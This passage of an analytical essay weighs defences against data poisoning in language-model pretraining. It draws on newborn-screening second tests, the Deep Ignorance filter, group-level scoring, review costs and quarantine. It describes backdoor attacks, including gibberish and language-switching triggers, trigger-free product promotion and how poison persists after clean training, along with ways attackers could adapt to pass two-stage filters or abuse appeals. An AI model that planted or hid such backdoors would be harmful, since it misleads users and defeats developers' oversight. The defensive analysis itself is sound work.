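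The Mayo Clinic was an early developer of these second tests. *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* (Gavrilov, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a group of metabolic disorders. The first test checks for abnormal levels of propionylcarnitine and methionine, but these can also be abnormal for other reasons, such as a lack of vitamin B12 in the mother. The second test measures three other substances that help to tell the causes apart.

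In 2012 and 2013, the clinic screened 142,517 Minnesota newborns and ran the second test on 1,618 of them. Four had a disorder, so the first test alone had a precision of 0.25%. The number of abnormal results on the second test is unknown because state law required the clinic to delete the records. In other samples, about 5% of second tests were abnormal. At that rate, the second test would have cut the false-positive rate from 1.1% to about 0.05% and raised precision to about 5%. Gavrilov and colleagues suggest a false-positive rate below 0.01%, but they assume only 16 false positives, a number they chose arbitrarily. Even 16 false positives would give a rate of 0.011%.

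Three other sources give counts for both stages. *Screening for Methylmalonic and Propionic Acidemia* covers similar disorders in Wisconsin. *Evaluation of a New Laboratory Protocol for Newborn Screening* covers screening in New Zealand for congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), a hormone disorder that can be fatal in the first weeks of life. *Harnessing Next-Generation Sequencing as a Timely and Accurate Second-Tier Screening Test* covers six metabolic disorders, with DNA sequencing as the second test.

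| | Wisconsin | New Zealand | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns screened | 458,139 | 232,542 | 22,883 |
| Sent to the second test | 1,685 | 2,403 | 421 |
| Left after the second test | 167 | 109 | 7 |
| Affected | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| False-positive rate, first test | 0.36% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate, both tests | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Precision, first test | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
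| Precision, both tests | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| False positives repeated | 9% | 4% | 1% |

The counts aren't quite comparable, because Wisconsin referred some babies on the first test alone and New Zealand left out 121 abnormal results from premature babies who were due to give another sample anyway. But the second tests clearly removed most of the false positives, repeating between 1% and 9% of them. A second test of that quality would raise the precision of the first poison test above from 0.09% to between 1% and 8%.

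### Disorders nearly as rare as 1 ppm

The closest match to a prevalence of 1 ppm is GAMT deficiency, a disorder of creatine metabolism that affects between 1 in 550,000 and 1 in 2.64 million babies. According to an abstract in the *2023 APHL/ISNS Newborn Screening Symposium*, New York screened 971,922 newborns for it and referred 28 to specialists. One had GAMT deficiency, and two had other metabolic disorders.

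New York also sequences the relevant gene but refers every flagged baby regardless of the result, so these figures describe the first test. That test had a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. If it missed no affected babies, its likelihood ratio was about 36,000, compared with 98 for the best published poison detector discussed earlier. Its precision was still only 3.6%. *Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics* recommends a precision above 50%, the same level at which Axelsson expected people to lose faith in an alarm.

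Screening for Krabbe disease, a disorder that destroys the nervous system, shows how much precision depends on the choice of second test. Laboratories first measure the activity of an enzyme, which is low in affected babies. New York began screening in 2006 and used a gene test as the second stage. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* (Matern, Basheeruddin and colleagues, 2024) reports that after eight years, this strategy had a precision of only 1.4% for the severe infantile form. Some gene variants reduce the enzyme's activity without causing disease, so a baby with one of them can have abnormal results on both tests without having the disease.

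Several US states now also measure psychosine, a substance that builds up in patients. Matern and colleagues recalculated results from seven states, which had found 11 infantile cases in more than 2.7 million newborns, or about 4 ppm. If the states had reported only babies with low enzyme activity and at least 10 nanomoles of psychosine per litre, they would have caught all 11 cases with only two false positives, both caused by a laboratory error.

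This threshold would miss later-onset forms of the disease, and 11 cases are too few to prove near-perfect recall. A test with a true recall of 76% would catch all 11 about 5% of the time. But the psychosine test is plainly the better second test, because it measures a consequence of the disease, whereas the gene test often only shows why the enzyme activity is low.

A second test also adds little laboratory work. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* (Basheeruddin, Shao et al., 2021) reports that in Illinois, only 288 of 497,147 newborns' samples were sent for one.

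### Shared mistakes in premature babies

In Sweden's CAH screening programme, a second test worked well on average but failed completely for one group. Engström, Zetterström and colleagues describe the test they added, which measures five steroid hormones, in *Neonatal Screening for CAH in Sweden* (2026). One of the hormones, 21-deoxycortisol, was undetectable in all 155 earlier false positives that they retested and detectable in 42 of 49 confirmed cases. To avoid missing cases where it was undetectable, they also referred babies with a high ratio of certain other steroids.

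Over three years, the new procedure would have raised precision from 7% to 39%, and from 14% to 84% in full-term babies. But for babies born at 34 weeks or earlier, the first version of the second test did not reduce false positives. Engström and colleagues then re-examined samples from all nine babies in this group diagnosed since 1986, and raised the group's threshold for the steroid ratio. They also raised the first test's threshold for babies born at 35 or 36 weeks, who made up less than 4% of births but 45% of second tests. With the new thresholds, false positives among premature babies fell by 65%.

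In New Zealand, 81 of the 98 remaining false positives came from babies in intensive care. The errors of a two-stage poison filter could similarly cluster in a few languages or formats.

Second tests can also reduce recall. *Wisconsin's Screening Algorithm for the Identification of Newborns with Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* notes that second tests have cut false positives by more than 90% in several laboratories, but it cites a ten-year review in Minnesota that found 15 missed cases. Four of those babies had a normal first result, so the second test probably cleared the other 11.

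### Why second tests work for newborns

A second test helps mainly because a disorder often changes the levels of several substances in the blood, so the second test can measure something the first did not. New measurements aren't always necessary, though. *Digital-Tier Strategy Improves Newborn Screening for Glutaric Aciduria Type 1* describes a statistical analysis of existing results from 1,025,953 newborns in Heidelberg that reduced false positives by more than 90% and still identified every confirmed case. Reanalyzing the same data can evidently help if the first test used only a small part of them.

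Poison detection has fewer independent signals than newborn screening, because most of the evidence is in the text. By analogy with Krabbe disease, a good second test would measure something close to the harm, such as whether training a small model on the flagged documents gives it an unwanted behaviour. Another measure of how strange the text looks would be more likely to repeat the first test's mistakes. Training a model would take a lot of compute, but the developer would only have to do it for the flagged documents. If the first test flags 0.1% of the corpus, the second can use 1,000 times as much compute per document for the same total.

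Screening laboratories also learn from their mistakes, because doctors eventually diagnose or clear the babies they see. The Mayo Clinic's database holds 816 confirmed cases of the disorders covered in its second-test study. Developers have no comparable collection of real poisoned documents.

Finally, an attacker can adapt to a poison filter in a way that a disease can't adapt to newborn screening. The filter removes only documents that fail both stages, so an attacker who knows both can try to write documents that pass at least one. Recall could then fall close to zero, even if the two tests' false positives were independent.

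### A word list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage filter to find technical biology related to biological weapons, not poison, in a real pretraining corpus. They wanted to build an open model that lacked this knowledge and that others could not easily retrain to acquire it. Their corpus had 410 million web documents and about 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document, which is close to the 1,000 assumed in the prevalence calculations.

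The filter worked in two steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. The filter passed on every document that contained at least two of them.
2. A small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored what the word list had passed on. The filter removed documents above a chosen score.

O'Brien and colleagues tried several versions, including one that removed everything the word list flagged. They also filtered the 89 million documents used in a final training stage, which contained more scientific text.

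| Filter | Removed from the main corpus | Removed from the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

On a labelled test set, the word list had 98% recall and 44% precision. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 69%, although the list flagged only 8.4% of the whole corpus. The test set was much harder than the corpus as a whole because its clean documents included many general biology papers and web pages that the researchers had chosen because the list flagged them. The 69% is therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary web text the list would remove.

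### Why this filter can be imprecise

The labelled data also give a rough estimate of how common the target was. A language model labelled about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged, and judged 11% of them relevant. If that sample was typical and the labels were right, just under 1% of the corpus was relevant, or nearly 10,000 ppm.

At that prevalence, the word list alone removes about eight clean documents for every relevant one. A poison detector with the same error rates would remove about 77,000 clean documents for every poisoned one if 1 ppm of the documents were poisoned. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would still leave far too many false positives. If this corpus contained 250 poisoned documents and a filter caught them all while removing 0.94% of the corpus, only about 0.006% of the removed documents would be poisoned.

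The lost text did little measurable harm to the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters:

| Filter in the main corpus and final stage | Score on the unwanted knowledge | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone in both | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list in the main corpus, both steps in the final stage | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps in both | 25.7% | 57.4% |

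Guessing would score about 25% on the unwanted knowledge. The filtered models also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of training on relevant text. The differences on general benchmarks are small and may be partly due to chance, but they support the argument that a developer can remove several per cent of a corpus with little harm to the model. They don't show that a similar share of every group of documents can be removed with little harm, because these benchmarks mostly test common knowledge and reasoning in English.

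Building and running the two-step filter took 0.83% as much computation as training. Without the word list, the classifier would have had to score every document, which would have raised the figure to about 3.5% if the flagged documents were of average length. The word list saved some computation, but a developer could have done without it.

The researchers trained the classifier partly on documents that the word list had flagged, many of them labelled as clean. This is a sensible way to stop a second test from repeating the first one's mistakes, but it didn't prevent all of them. With the lower threshold, the filter still deleted a news article about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Most of the documents it removed from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, also appeared harmless. O'Brien and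 colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

### Testing related documents together

Another kind of second test looks at many documents at once, such as all those that share a rare string or come from the same source. A detector can average the scores of all the documents in such a group. If poisoned documents score *d* standard deviations above clean ones on average, and the *n* documents in a group have independent scores, then:

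distance between group averages = *d* × √*n* standard deviations

The fluent poisoned passages that Qian tested had perplexities about a third of a standard deviation higher, on average, than clean ones. If scores follow bell curves, a detector using perplexity would have to flag 83% of clean documents to catch 90% of the poisoned ones. If it instead averaged perplexity over groups of 250, the poisoned and clean averages would be 5.3 standard deviations apart, and it could catch 90% of poisoned groups while flagging only about 1 clean group in 30,000.

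A billion documents make 4 million groups of 250. If the 1,000 poisoned documents make up four of those groups, the detector would catch 3.6 of them on average and wrongly flag about 130 clean groups. Its precision would be just under 3%, which is still low, but the same evidence was almost worthless for single documents.

This calculation assumes that the scores within a group are independent, and in practice they rarely will be. Pages from one website usually share a template, with the same menus, legal notices or layout of product codes. If the template raises the score of one page, it raises the scores of all of them, and averaging can't remove an error that every page shares. If *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two clean documents in the same group, the group counts as only

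*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent documents. Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Correlation within groups | 250 documents count as | Clean groups flagged at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 72 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60% |

Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.990 with groups of 20, which suggests a moderate loss of this kind. If the scores followed normal distributions, 20 independent documents would have given an AUC above 0.999, and about ten would have given 0.990.

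False positives also do more damage when the detector removes whole groups of documents, because one mistake can delete hundreds of pages or an entire website. If most of a small language's text comes from a few sites, wrongly flagging one of them could remove much of that text.

Grouping documents by a shared string can still produce false positives, because many strings in a large corpus recur a few hundred times, including licence notices, part numbers and email signatures. If a detector tested 100 million of them with a false-positive rate of 1 in a million, it would wrongly flag 100 groups, or about 25,000 documents at 250 per group. The method also depends on the trigger being rare. If 250 poisoned documents share an ordinary string with 24,750 clean ones, the same weak evidence moves the group's average by only about half a standard deviation. If the trigger is a situation instead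 of a string, the poisoned documents may share no distinctive wording.

A developer can avoid some of the bulk errors by stripping out template text before scoring, treating near-copies as one document, and comparing each website with others of the same kind. Counting near-copies once would weaken the evidence against an attack made of near-copies, but ordinary deduplication should remove most of them anyway.

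Grouping may be more useful after a document-level test than instead of one. Suppose this section's first test has flagged a million clean documents and 950 of the 1,000 poisoned ones. Suppose also that the poisoned documents form four groups of 250, each with its own rare string. The test would have flagged about 95% of the documents containing each of these strings, compared with 0.1% of clean documents overall. A developer could therefore look for strings that appear almost only in flagged documents.

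How well this works depends on how the million false positives are distributed. If they were scattered at random, practically no clean string would meet the condition. If 1% of them came from templates with 250 pages each, about 40 clean groups would appear alongside the four poisoned ones. Precision would then be 9%, and a person could check that many groups. If all of them came from such templates, there would be 4,000 clean groups and precision would fall back to 0.1%.

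## Reviewing or quarantining flagged documents instead of deleting them

A developer can have people or a language model review the documents that a detector flags, instead of deleting them all. The developer can also set the documents aside, use only some of them, or choose when in training to use them. Each option can recover clean text that deletion would lose, but reviewing takes time or money, and some of the poisoned text may return with the clean text.

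### When deletion is worth it

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged document is poisoned. (For the average flagged document this is the detector's precision, whereas *p* stood for prevalence in earlier formulas.) Let *h* be the harm from keeping a poisoned document and *v* the value of a clean one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of *p* × *h*, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *v*. Deletion is therefore better if

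*p* > *v* ÷ (*v* + *h*)

In the billion-document example, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 11,000 clean documents for every poisoned one it catches. Deleting every flagged document is worthwhile only if keeping one poisoned document would do more harm than losing about 11,000 clean ones.

Suppose that it does as much harm as 100,000 ordinary web pages are worth, and that a text in a scarce language is worth 100 ordinary pages. The rule then gives different answers for the two:

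| Flagged document | Value | Delete if *p* is above | Actual *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable web page | 1 | 0.001% | 0.009% | Delete |
| Text in a scarce language | 100 | 0.1% | 0.009% | Keep |

These values are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. Olmo 3's developers had many more web pages than they needed, while a language with a few thousand documents has none to spare.

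The developer should also calculate the probability that a flagged document is poisoned separately for each group, because detectors flag some groups' clean text far more often than others'. If a detector flags 90% of poisoned documents and 40% of clean documents in a language, a flagged document in that language has only about a 0.0002% chance of being poisoned at a prevalence of 1 ppm. The developer should keep such a document even if it is worth no more than an ordinary web page.

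### Why harm per document is hard to set

A poisoned document probably does no harm by itself, since the gibberish attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250. The harm from keeping one therefore depends on how many others the developer keeps.

Suppose an attack does nothing with up to 100 poisoned documents and causes total harm *H* with any more. If 250 would otherwise reach the model, deleting 149 prevents no harm, and deleting the 150th prevents all of it. Dividing *H* by 150 gives an average, but no single deletion is worth that amount. The real threshold is probably less sharp, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

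The harm may also depend on where a document appears in training. A model is trained on examples in batches and updated after each batch. When Souly and colleagues packed poisoned examples more densely into batches, it took more of them to teach the model the behaviour. They suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters as well as the number of examples.

It is easier to judge the whole policy than each document. Deleting everything flagged is worthwhile if

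chance of an attack × chance that deletion stops it × *H* > number of clean documents flagged × *v*

With a 1% false-positive rate, the right-hand side is the value of 10 million pages. If there is a 50% chance of an attack and deletion would stop nine attacks in ten, *H* has to exceed the value of about 22 million pages, or 2% of the corpus. If the chance of an attack is only 1%, *H* has to exceed the value of 1.1 billion pages. A developer might still delete the flagged pages if replaceable pages are worth almost nothing. However, nobody has a good estimate of the chance of an attack.

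### What review costs

At two minutes per document, a person can review 30 flagged documents an hour. That is two and a half times the rate Erbacher assumed for network alarms. Most people couldn't carefully read a document of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, in two minutes.

The table uses a working year of 2,000 hours and a cost of $30 an hour. For comparison, it gives the cost of having a language model review the same documents. Prices for commercial models range from cents to several dollars per million tokens, so the table uses $1 as a round figure. It allows 1,500 tokens per document to cover the instructions and a short answer.

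| Flagged documents | Working years for people | Cost of people | Cost of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 167 | $10 million | $15,000 |
| 1 million | 17 | $1 million | $1,500 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | $100,000 | $150 |

Human review costs $1 per document at these rates. A replaceable web page is surely worth less than that to a developer who has billions of them, so it makes little sense to pay for a review instead of deleting the page.

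Scarce text is a better candidate for review. In the earlier example of a small language with 100,000 documents, a perplexity filter wrongly flagged 40,000. Reviewing them would take one person eight months and cost $40,000, which a developer who cares about the language could reasonably pay.

Model review is so much cheaper that price is hardly an obstacle. Even a model that costs ten times as much could review 10 million documents for $150,000. But the model also has to be accurate. If it caught 90% of the poisoned documents it was shown and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, about 100,000 clean documents and 810 poisoned ones would remain, a precision of 0.8%. People could review those in under two years of work. These error rates are assumptions, and a reviewing model that makes the same mistakes as the first detector would do worse. A poisoned document may also contain text written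 to influence a model that reads it.

Stamp faced the same choice with his detector for misused Windows commands. He expected false alarms to flood the analysts and hide the real ones, so he advised at least filtering out known harmless commands before sending alerts to people. But he also took the false alarms as a sign that full automation may never be possible. Both conclusions are reasonable, and together they suggest having people review only the few cases that earlier steps could not settle.

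### Why a sample says little about poison

A developer who can't review every flagged document might review a random sample of 1,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector's precision is 0.09%, so the sample would contain about one poisoned document on average. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would find none 41% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the corpus is clean.

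For a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, reviewers would have to read about 3,300 flagged documents, which would take 110 hours. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the review would take ten times as long. Even then, one discovery would give only a very rough estimate of how many poisoned documents there are.

The same sample is much more useful for learning about false positives. If poetry accounted for 5% of the flags, about 50 of the 1,000 documents would be poems. The developer could then check what share of the corpus's poetry the detector flags and adjust the threshold for poems.

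### How often people miss rare targets

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise poison when they see it, but research on visual search suggests they may miss a larger share of it when it is rare. In a simulated baggage screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*), lowering the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

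The effect also appears in experts doing their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

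| | Hospital, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital readers had missed, so those seven were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the settings differed in more than prevalence and only one radiologist read each case in the hospital. Testing at 1% prevalence in the laboratory would have required reading thousands of extra mammograms. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

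*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Miss rates in this field typically rise from about 10% to 30–40% when targets are rare. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias, and because more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

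*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

Very few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, and poisoned documents make up well under 1% of the flags in the billion-document example. A full-time reviewer would see a poisoned document about once a week at a precision of 0.09%, and about once every nine weeks at 0.009%. The closest evidence comes from an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so low expectations may not be the only reason they missed them.

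### Whether the effect carries over to reading documents

Unlike most of the people in these experiments, reviewers of flagged documents would have nobody who could tell them whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned this after every trial. This feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably encourages people to keep answering "nothing". Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how many poisoned documents a reviewer would miss.

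Without feedback, people can also make the opposite error. In some experiments, people sorting items one at a time began to count more borderline items as targets when real targets became rare. Judging whether a document is poisoned is at least as similar to this kind of sorting as it is to searching an X-ray image. After a week of harmless documents, a reviewer might start rejecting odd ones that they would have passed on the first day.

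Either error would do harm. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would flag 900 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. If reviewers did as well as the radiologists in the hospital, and the developer restored every document they cleared, the developer would restore 8 million of the clean documents but also 270 of the poisoned ones. The detector would have missed another 100, so the model would be trained on 370 poisoned documents, more than the gibberish attack needs. Deleting all the flagged documents would leave only the 100 that the detector missed.

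Combined recall for both steps would be 90% × 70% = 63%. That is barely enough against an attack of 250 poisoned documents, which requires 60%, and too little against one of 500, which requires 80%.

Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that researchers tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success with mixing in known targets. A developer could similarly add test documents to the reviewers' queue, but the documents would have to resemble the real poison, and the developer usually doesn't know what that looks like.

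The best remedy depends on why reviewers miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. If mind wandering is also the main reason document reviewers miss poisoned documents, shorter shifts may help more than better instructions.

### Poison that reads as ordinary text

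The radiologists had the advantage of knowing what cancer looks like. A reviewer can easily recognise gibberish, but that doesn't show that someone planted it. The flagged documents would include plenty of encoded data and badly scanned pages, and the reviewer would have to decide which strange text was malicious.

Other kinds of poison may not look strange. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour a product or a false claim for every user. A reviewer with more than two minutes can look up a factual claim, but a page recommending one brand of printer over another looks like any other product review. The sign of an attack would be hundreds of pages recommending the same brand, which a reviewer can't see by reading one of them.

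The unwanted behaviour may not be in the text. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned specific responses that never appeared in its training data, and they note that defenders can't rely on filtering alone to stop such an attack.

Reviewers would do better judging related documents in groups than one at a time. If twenty pages share an unusual phrase, seeing them together with their sources and dates gives a reviewer evidence that the text of each page lacks. Grouping also reduces the number of decisions reviewers have to make.

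### Options between keeping and deleting

The table compares the documents one model would be trained on under each option in the billion-document example, with a 1% false-positive rate. The review row uses the hospital radiologists' error rates.

| Treatment of flagged documents | Flagged clean documents used | Poisoned documents the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 0 | 100 |
| Hold all back | 0 for now | 100 |
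| Use a random tenth | 1 million | 190 |
| Restore what reviewers clear | 8 million | 370 |
| Use all of them early in training | 10 million | 1,000, followed by clean text |

Quarantining flagged documents has the same effect on the current model as deleting them, but the developer can still change the decision. Storage is easy, since 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each take up roughly 40 gigabytes. If someone later discloses an attack or finds a trigger, the developer can search the quarantined documents for it. A better detector can also rescore them with little compute, and about 90 per million of them are poisoned, compared with one per million in the full corpus.

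The main risk of quarantine is that no new evidence ever arrives, in which case it amounts to deletion. Text about current events also loses value during the delay. A fixed date for deciding would help. If there is still no new evidence by then, the developer could delete ordinary pages by default and restore scarce texts, accepting that some of the restored texts may be poisoned.

**Using fewer of them.** A developer can also give flagged documents a lower chance of selection, as GPT-3's developers did with low quality scores. If *M* documents belong to an attack, the detector has recall *r* and the model can read *k* of them without harm, the developer can use at most this share of the flagged documents:

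[*k* ÷ *M* − (1 − *r*)] ÷ *r*

With 90% recall and *k* set at 100, the result depends heavily on the size of the attack:

| Poisoned documents in the attack | Poisoned documents the detector misses | Share of flagged documents the developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 33% |
| 500 | 50 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0% |

These are upper limits with no margin for chance, and the developer doesn't know the size of the attack. If the developer used a tenth of the flagged documents, about 48 of an attack's 250 poisoned documents would remain in the training data. That is fairly safe, but it recovers only a tenth of the clean text that was flagged, which is too little for a scarce language, where the developer wants nearly all of it.

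Another version keeps every flagged document but makes the model learn less from each. This may not weaken the poison in proportion. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments by Souly and colleagues, a learning rate 16 times lower raised the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed only 4.5 times. The comparison is loose because a lower learning rate also reduces what the model learns from clean examples, but it suggests leaving documents out is safer.

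Using the flagged documents near the start of the training run would keep all of their text, and the large amount of clean text that follows may remove any planted behaviour. The evidence comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues in which the planted behaviour was switching from English to German. They trained on three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data until the behaviour worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

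The effect faded slowly, and at a different pace for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. In a separate test with five batches made up entirely of poison, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean text as the last. That test used about 5,000 poisoned examples, so an attack of 250 documents might fade sooner. A full training run would also provide far more clean text than these tests did.

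At first, the backdoor sometimes responded to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which gave testers a chance to notice it. Clean training soon eliminated these responses, while the response to the real trigger lasted longer. Placing poisoned documents early in training could therefore leave a weaker backdoor that is harder to find.

The results from fine-tuning are more encouraging. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first in the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. But in one comparison, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed when placed at the start of fine-tuning and not when placed at the end. The researchers have no good explanation for this, so relying on the order of the data as a defence would be risky.

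Developers can't rely on post-training to remove the remaining backdoors either. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned still responded to the trigger with gibberish up to 100% of the time after post-training. Souly and colleagues removed most of their language-switching backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English, but a developer who doesn't know the planted behaviour can't target it this way.

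Placing flagged documents early in training may also waste the clean ones, because a model that forgets poison is likely to forget some of what it learned from the clean documents around it. If most of a small language's documents were flagged, the model would train on them early and then see hardly any more of that language.

A developer could publish which websites lost many pages and let their owners appeal. One decision could then restore thousands of documents, and a publisher or someone who speaks the document's language can provide evidence that isn't in the text, such as who wrote it and when. Appeals would also help when an adversary deliberately provokes false positives to swamp reviewers or remove a rival's text. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a safety classifier reject harmless questions that mentioned a chosen company.

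Attackers can appeal too, and they may be more motivated than most website owners. If the owners of one in 1,000 flagged clean documents appealed, and the attacker appealed for all 900 flagged poisoned ones, reviewers would have only about 11,000 documents to read. About 8% of these would be poisoned, a far higher share than in the full set of flags. But each successful appeal would show the attacker what gets through, so reviewers should consider the source's history as well as the document's text.

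Appeals also can't restore text to a model that has already been trained, and many people will never learn that a filter removed their writing. The forum members and small-language bloggers whose text is hardest to replace are probably among the least likely to ask for it back. The developer would have to look for unusual patterns in what the filter removed and restore these writers' documents without waiting for a request.
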